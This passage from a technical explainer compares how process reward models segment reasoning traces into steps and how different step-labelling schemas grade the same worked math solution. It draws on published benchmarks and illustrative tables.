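| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | own chunks | 6.8 | 768 | 73.3% |

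The average step grew from a little over 70 tokens to between 110 and 120.

Fewer steps reduce the computation needed for labelling. To label a chunk, Xiong and colleagues had the model finish the solution 16 times from the end of that chunk and counted how often it reached the right answer. The smaller model's training data had 5.46 million steps when cut at line breaks and 3.46 million when cut into chunks, so at 16 attempts per step, chunking saves about 32 million attempts. Under their absolute rule, a chunk is good if at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. Under one of their relative rules, it is good if the success rate stays above a set fraction (0.8 for the smaller model) of the rate before the chunk. A fall from 60% to 55% passes, while a fall to 40% fails. Both rules measure a chunk's utility rather than its validity.

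The team then trained judges on both versions of the data and tested them on ProcessBench. All the judges started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Judge's training | Labels | Cut at line breaks | Cut into chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | absolute | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised | relative | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | absolute | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | relative | 31.0 | 36.2 |

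Chunks made no real difference to the supervised judges, but they raised the scores of the judges trained by reinforcement learning by four to five points. Most of the gain came from the harder problems. With relative labels, the score rose from 17.3 to 26.3 on OlympiadBench but only from 46.3 to 46.9 on GSM8K.

Xiong and colleagues think that chunks remove noisy, uninformative steps and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. But the supervised judges give only a verdict, while those trained with reinforcement learning reason about the chunk first, and a complete thought may give them more to reason about. Judges trained on chunks may also find the test more familiar, because ProcessBench's solutions were re-cut into logically complete steps. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised judges would have had the same advantage.

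When a model marks its own chunks, a judge can also check each one as soon as it is finished, while the model is still writing. In one experiment, the model rewrote a rejected chunk up to five times, which raised the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 from 73.3% to 79.0%. The experiment didn't test the same method with steps split at line breaks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the model set the boundaries.

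All of these solutions are short. Xiong and colleagues expect chunks to be especially useful for long reasoning traces, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

### Cutting where the model is unsure

Other methods use the model's uncertainty to set the boundaries. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) places a boundary wherever the token the model wrote had a probability below a threshold, on the theory that the model was making a decision there.

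Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, use token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17. The two measures can give different results. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%, then writes the second. The written token has a low probability, but the entropy is only 0.20 because the first token had most of the probability.

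In an invented passage that illustrates the rules, a train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours, and the question is how far it travels in a four-hour trip that includes a half-hour stop. The passage has three lines, separated by double line breaks.

> The speed is 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60 km/h.
>
> Therefore it covers 60 × 4 = 240 km. Wait, it stops for half an hour.
>
> So it moves for 3.5 hours and covers 60 × 3.5 = 210 km.

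If every word, number and symbol is one token, the passage has 39. Suppose the model was nearly certain of all but five of them:

| Position | Token | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Therefore | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 12 | covers | 0.35 | 1.3 |
| 19 | Wait | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| 21 | stops | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 26 | So | 0.60 | 1.2 |

*AdaptiveStep* sets its threshold so that a chosen proportion of tokens falls below it. At 5%, the two least probable tokens qualify, so the method cuts at "Wait" and at "stops". The second cut falls inside a sentence. The description is also unclear about whether the cut goes before or after the token. In one place the uncertain token may start a new step, but in the formal definition it ends the old one. Zheng and colleagues say in their survey of PRMs that the method sharpens PRM judgements.

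PRPO takes the k tokens with the highest entropy, requires the cuts to be at least m tokens apart, and starts a new piece at each remaining token. With k = 2 and m = 5, it picks "stops" and "Wait", which are only two tokens apart. The published procedure works from left to right, so it keeps "Wait" and drops "stops", although "stops" has the higher entropy. It doesn't look for a replacement, so there is one cut instead of two.

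Ding and colleagues set k to 5 and m to 10 regardless of output length, so a solution has at most six pieces. A solution at their limit of 2,048 tokens would average at least 341 tokens per piece.

An entropy threshold without a limit on the number of cuts creates the opposite problem, steps that are too short. *Believe Your Model* (2026) reports a test that cut wherever entropy exceeded 0.672. That rule would cut the train passage at all five uncertain tokens, and two of the six pieces would be "Therefore it" and "Wait, it". The steps in the test were also far too short, so the researchers added a minimum length of 200 tokens. They prefer to split at double line breaks for reasoning tasks because this keeps paragraphs whole.

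Belkhiter and colleagues object that entropy cuts often fall between equations and that the method needs access to the model's internals. Training could also change a model's confidence and so move the step boundaries. Ding and colleagues respond to this concern by citing earlier work in which high-entropy tokens generally became more uncertain during training while other tokens stayed fairly stable.

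They also tested whether it matters where the cuts fall. While training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems, they had a PRM score each piece and used these scores to supplement the reward for the final answer.

| Training signal | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 61.2% |
| With PRM scores, random cuts | 2.4% |
| With PRM scores, equal pieces | 29.8% |
| With PRM scores, entropy cuts | 64.4% |

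Ding and colleagues' explanation is that random and equal pieces mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any score rewards some mistakes or punishes some good work. But entropy cuts could mix the two as well in pieces of several hundred tokens. A PRM may also give erratic scores to text that stops in the middle of an equation. Training must have broken down in the run with 2.4% accuracy, since the untrained model scored 49.8%. The comparison shows that bad cuts can do great harm, but it doesn't show that entropy cuts are better than line breaks, which it didn't test.

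### Marker words and token budgets

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, cut the reasoning before phrases that often open a new stage. They sort these into confusion phrases (such as "Wait", "However" and "Alternatively"), progression phrases (such as "First," and "Next") and summary phrases (such as "So" and "Therefore"). A confusion phrase always starts a new piece, but the others do so only after a double line break, which prevents a cut at every "so".

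The first pass splits the train passage into four pieces, at "Therefore", "So" and "Wait". "Therefore" and "So" qualify because each follows a double line break, which "Wait" doesn't need. The procedure then merges pieces that are too short. If the minimum is eight tokens, "Wait, it stops for half an hour" is one token short. It joins the recalculation because a short confusion piece always joins the text after it. A short progression piece usually does the same, while a short summary piece joins the text before it.

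These rules put doubt in a separate step from the work being doubted. Nie and colleagues want to shorten reasoning by training the model to avoid needless checks, which confusion phrases often introduce, without discouraging the work before them. They estimate a step's importance from how strongly certain parts of the network attend to it while the model writes the final answer. To find those parts, they had three language models label steps as essential or redundant, and kept only the steps on which all three agreed. Agreement before this filter was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (read like Cohen's kappa) of 0.59 for one model's traces and 0.64 for the other's.

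The phrase list contains wording typical of particular models, such as "Hmm, let me double-check" and "I guess another way". A model that expresses doubt in other words, or in another language, would get different boundaries.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a trace into pieces of about 350 tokens, each extended to the next line break, with almost no regard for content. A trace can have at most 25 pieces, so traces longer than 8,750 tokens are split into larger pieces. With a budget of 12 tokens, the first count in the train passage ends at "covers", so the first piece extends to the end of the second line. The third line becomes the second piece.

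The researchers also use this method to shorten traces. After each piece, they measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If a correct trace is too long, they apply most of the penalty to the pieces that raised this probability least. They compared four kinds of boundary for this purpose, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each.

| Boundary | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
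|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.3% | 1,319 | 21.3% | 4,128 |
| Line break | 84.4% | 1,450 | 22.5% | 4,307 |
| Marker word | 85.7% | 1,788 | 23.3% | 5,306 |
| Token budget | 86.5% | 1,597 | 23.3% | 4,627 |

Splitting by sentence gave the shortest answers and the lowest accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that fragmented steps make importance estimates less reliable. The other three methods gave similar results, and in a separate test of the token budget, pieces much smaller or larger than 350 tokens did worse. The size of the pieces may therefore matter more here than exactly where they begin.

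Equal pieces work here, even though they ruined PRPO's training, because Li and colleagues only compare the model's confidence in the answer before and after each piece, which they can do wherever it ends. PRPO's PRM, by contrast, has to score the quality of the reasoning in each piece. Extending each piece to a line break also avoids most cuts in the middle of an equation.

### Pieces for graders and pieces for rewards

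Under the settings above, the rules divide the train passage like this:

| Rule | First piece | Second piece | Third piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double line breaks | The speed … 60 km/h. | Therefore … half an hour. | So … 210 km. |
| *AdaptiveStep*, cutting before the token | The speed … 240 km. | Wait, it | stops … 210 km. |
| PRPO | The speed … 240 km. | Wait, … 210 km. | none |
| Marker words | The speed … 60 km/h. | Therefore … 240 km. | Wait, … 210 km. |
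| Token budget | The speed … half an hour. | So … 210 km. | none |

The marker-word pieces are the easiest for a person to grade. The first is right, the second is wrong because it ignores the stop, and the third corrects the mistake. StepWiser's principles would probably produce the same three pieces, since each has its own purpose and "Wait" begins a new phase. Splitting at line breaks puts the mistake and the doubt about it in one piece, and splitting by token budget puts the correct speed in with them. The piece "Wait, it" can't be sensibly labeled.

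PRPO, the marker-word method and the token budget are all designed to assign rewards in training, so their pieces don't need to make sense to a reader. Researchers training a model can read its probabilities or attention with little extra work. An outside grader often can't because, as Belkhiter and colleagues point out, many commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning. Entropy cuts would also be awkward for a shared benchmark, because different models would assign different probabilities to the same text and so place the boundaries differently. Graders could borrow the marker-word rule, which Nie and colleagues use for rewards, because it needs only the text.

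In theory, StepWiser is the best suited to human graders, because a person can read its three principles, apply them and argue about a boundary. But Xiong and colleagues labelled their chunks automatically, so their results don't show whether people would agree more often about chunks than about paragraphs.

Chunks also locate errors less precisely. In the complex-number example, one chunk correctly expands z² + 4i − 3 but then loses the −i from z − i + 2. Splitting at line breaks puts these two expansions in separate steps, so a grader could accept one and reject the other. A grader has to reject the whole chunk, unless the schema also requires marking the first wrong line, as DeltaBench's does for its sections.

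## One solution labelled under each rule

Here is the pencil solution again. Mia buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 15 and shares the rest equally among 3 friends.

> (1) "I need the total number of pencils first."
> (2) "4 boxes of 12 is 46 pencils."
> (3) "Taking away 15 leaves 31."
> (4) "The rest goes to 3 friends, so I must divide by 3."
> (5) "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48, so 33 are left."
> (6) "33 ÷ 3 = 11, so each friend gets 11."

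In the table, a tick means correct, a cross means incorrect and a dash means no label.

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Share incorrect | Covers self-correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind 2022 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 5/6 | no |
| LeanPRM | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 5/6 | no |
| ProcessBench | ✓ | first error (index 1) | – | – | – | – | – | no |
| PRM800K, phase 2 | neutral or positive | negative | – | – | – | – | – | partly |
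| Error carried forward | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1/6 | no |
| Hard2Verify | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 2/6 | no |
| Premise links | ✓ | native error | accumulation error | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 2/6 | no |
| Propagation and cessation | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | undecided | ✓ | ✓ | 2/6 or 3/6 | yes |
| InT | – | no critical error | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

In the rows marked "no", any labels for steps 5 and 6 are inferred from a literal reading of the published rule, because its designers didn't apply it to solutions in which the model corrects itself.

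The share of steps labelled incorrect in the same solution ranges from one sixth to five sixths, depending on the rule. A team that reported this share as the model's error rate could publish 17% or 83%.

### The debatable labels

Uesato and colleagues label a step correct only if all the steps so far are correct. Step 5 corrects the false product in step 2, but step 2 is still part of the solution, so step 5 is labelled incorrect.

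PRM800K is marked "partly" because a labeller who had overlooked the 46 could have rated step 5 positive for catching it. In phase 1, the solution would have continued from a different step 2, so steps 3 to 6 might never have existed.

The error-carried-forward row follows PRMBench only loosely. PRMBench defines one error type as a conflict between any two steps of a solution. Steps 2 and 5 conflict, but the definition doesn't specify which of them is at fault. Another type covers steps that can be removed without affecting the solution. Steps 1 to 4 all fit, since steps 5 and 6 solve the problem by themselves.

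The row for premise links shows the labels that result if the model finds the right links. The model could instead link step 4 to the 31 in step 3 because of the words "the rest", and step 5 to the mistake in step 2 because of "Wait". Neither link belongs there under Mukherjee and colleagues' definitions, because a reader can check both steps from the question alone. With both links, steps 4, 5 and 6 would all become accumulation errors, and the row would have the same five incorrect steps as DeepMind's.

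The label for step 4 is undecided because the step neither builds on the 46 nor corrects it. It scores 0 under Yang and colleagues' prompt unless it introduces a new idea, and a judge could decide either way on whether dividing by 3 is one.

InT's row is hypothetical in another way, because Yang, Bai and colleagues used the method only on failed attempts. The judge prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* also covers self-correction but treats step 2 differently. The judge reads what follows a step and marks the step incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw that began there, so step 2 is incorrect. Step 3's label is less clear, because step 5 replaces its 31 with 33 but the flaw began in step 2.

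*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) has a formal definition under which nothing in the solution is incorrect. It has two axioms:

- If every step is correct, the final answer is correct.
- If any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong.

Under the second axiom, even "4 boxes of 12 is 46 pencils" counts as a correct step, because the final answer, 11, is right. The definition assumes that a mistake always makes the final answer wrong, which isn't true when a later step corrects the mistake.

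### Merging four steps into one

Suppose the model had written steps 2 to 5 as a single paragraph:

> "4 boxes of 12 is 46 pencils. Taking away 15 leaves 31. The rest goes to 3 friends, so I must divide by 3. Wait, 4 × 12 is 48, so 33 are left."

The solution now has three steps: the plan, this paragraph and the final division. The paragraph gets a single label, which is "incorrect" if the label records whether it contains a mistake and "correct" if the label records whether someone can safely continue from the paragraph. The label would be "incorrect" under most of the rules in the table.

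The merger also affects the final division, which takes its 33 from the paragraph. With premise links, the division was labelled correct when the repair had its own step, but it becomes an accumulation error because the merged paragraph has a native error. A Hard2Verify annotator could still accept the division, because the 33 doesn't derive from the mistake.

The share of incorrect steps falls from 5/6 to 2/3 under DeepMind's rule and rises from 1/6 to 1/3 under error carried forward. ProcessBench's label doesn't change, because the first error is still in the second step. The noise-aware judge relies mainly on corrections that come after the step, so it loses that evidence when the correction is inside the step.

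Steps this long are ordinary in reflective traces. In Yang and colleagues' data, solutions average 2,339 tokens and 6.9 steps on GSM8K, or roughly 340 tokens per step, compared with about 500 per step on AIME 2024. The whole pencil solution has fewer than 100 tokens, so it could fit inside one of those steps.

Merging matters less when only the verdict on the whole solution is scored. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues split the proofs in IMO-GradingBench at paragraph boundaries and merged the pieces evenly when a proof had more than thirty. They scored only the verdict, so no step labels depended on where the pieces ended.

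### Matching the solution score to the labels

A PRM trained on labels that allow for repairs might give the original six steps these illustrative scores:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The product is about 0.011, the minimum is 0.10 and the last step's score is 0.95. All three are reasonable because they measure different things. The product and minimum are low because the solution almost certainly contains a wrong step, and the last score is high because the solution has almost certainly recovered by the end.

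The right way to combine the scores depends on the labels that the PRM learned from. Multiplication suits labels that stop at the first error. In phase 2 of PRM800K, every labelled step follows steps that the labeller accepted, so the PRM learns how likely a step is to be right if all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is right:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

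DeepMind's labels don't need this multiplication, because each label already covers all the steps so far. A PRM trained on them might give the pencil solution 0.95 for the first step, 0.10 for the second, and 0.05 for each of the last four. The last score is enough to reject the solution. Multiplying all six scores would count the same mistake five times and give about 0.0000006.

Under error carried forward, judging a solution by its last step's score can let a wrong answer pass. Suppose the model had never noticed its mistake and had ended with "31 ÷ 3 is 10, with 1 left over". That division is valid, so a PRM that had learned the rule well would give the step a high score even though the answer is wrong. The minimum step score would still be low because of the mistake in step 2.

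*PRISM* (2026) combines step labels with a separate verdict on the final answer. A correct step earns 1 point, a neutral step 0.5 and an incorrect step 0. If r is the average over the steps, the solution scores 0.5 + 0.5r when the verdict is "correct" and 0.3r when it is "incorrect".

Suppose steps 1 and 4 are neutral, steps 2 and 3 are incorrect, and steps 5 and 6 are correct. Then r is 0.5, and with a "correct" verdict the pencil solution scores 0.75. If steps 2 to 6 were all incorrect, r would be 0.08 and the score would be 0.54. The step rule affects the ranking among solutions with the same verdict, but it can't rank this one below a solution with an "incorrect" verdict, which scores at most 0.3.

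During training, LeanPRM's verifier gets no reward if it flags a step but approves the solution, so it can't learn to flag a mistake that is later repaired and still approve the sound solution.

Measures of a verifier's performance also have to fit the labels. The pencil solution contains one mistake but two incorrect steps under Hard2Verify's rule, so a verifier that flags only step 2 has a recall of 100% per mistake and 50% per step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports recall per step on Hard2Verify and per error on the ArxivMathGradingBench benchmark, so its two recall figures measure different things.

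### Converting between schemas

Labels for every step are easy to convert to a first-error label by taking the earliest step marked incorrect. That step must contain a mistake of its own, since it has no earlier error to inherit. In every row of the table that labels all six steps, the first error is step 2. The illustrative scores above give the same result if the first step below 0.5 counts as the error, as in Gan and colleagues' method. The conversion discards the later labels but needs no assumption about them.

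It can still change a verifier's measured performance, by 20 points for one of the critics that Pandit and colleagues tested both ways.

Premise-linked labels convert into the most other forms:

- Counting only native errors as incorrect gives error carried forward.
- Counting accumulation errors as well gives Hard2Verify's labels.
- Counting everything from the first native error onwards gives DeepMind's.

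The reverse conversions need an assumption or a second reading of the solution. "The first error is in step 2" is compatible with one, two or five incorrect steps. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* treats every step after an incorrect one as incorrect, though it acknowledges that a later step needn't depend on all the earlier ones. Filling in PRM800K's missing labels this way would train a PRM to label the correction in step 5 as a mistake.

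Removing the unlabelled steps avoids that assumption but makes the data unsuitable for testing. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 solutions in PRM800K's test set as usable for finding the first error, because the phase 2 solutions all end at that error. A verifier could locate the error in every such solution by always naming the last step.

Reducing three labels to two requires a decision about neutral steps. Suppose the labeller rated step 1 neutral. If neutral counts as positive, as Zheng and colleagues chose, the first error is still the wrong multiplication in step 2. If neutral counts as negative, the first error moves to step 1, and all six steps are then incorrect under DeepMind's rule.

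Changing the step boundaries causes a similar problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* rewrites each proof as a set of modules, checks them and converts the findings back into labels for Hard2Verify's original steps. If a checker rejected the merged pencil paragraph, its report would have to identify the faulty sentence to show which of the four original steps to flag.

### Where the rules agree and differ

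The rules that label steps for mistakes all accept step 1, unless a neutral label counts as an error, and all reject step 2. Their labels differ on the other four steps.

These differences can affect a verifier's score more than its mathematical ability does. Suppose three verifiers analyse the pencil solution without error, but each has learned a different labelling rule. The table shows how many of the six steps each verifier would label correctly on benchmarks using each of the three rules.

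| Verifier's rule | DeepMind's labels | Hard2Verify's labels | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard2Verify's | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Error carried forward | 2 | 5 | 6 |

On ProcessBench, all three would get the right answer.

Two rules can also agree for different reasons. Step 5 is correct under Hard2Verify's rule because it starts again from the question and doesn't use the 46, and under the cessation rule because it repairs the mistake. Suppose the model had written "Wait, I was 2 pencils short, so 31 + 2 = 33 are left" instead. This repairs the mistake just as well, so it is still correct under the cessation rule. But it uses the 31 from step 3, so Hard2Verify's rule, read literally, would make both the repair and the correct final answer incorrect.
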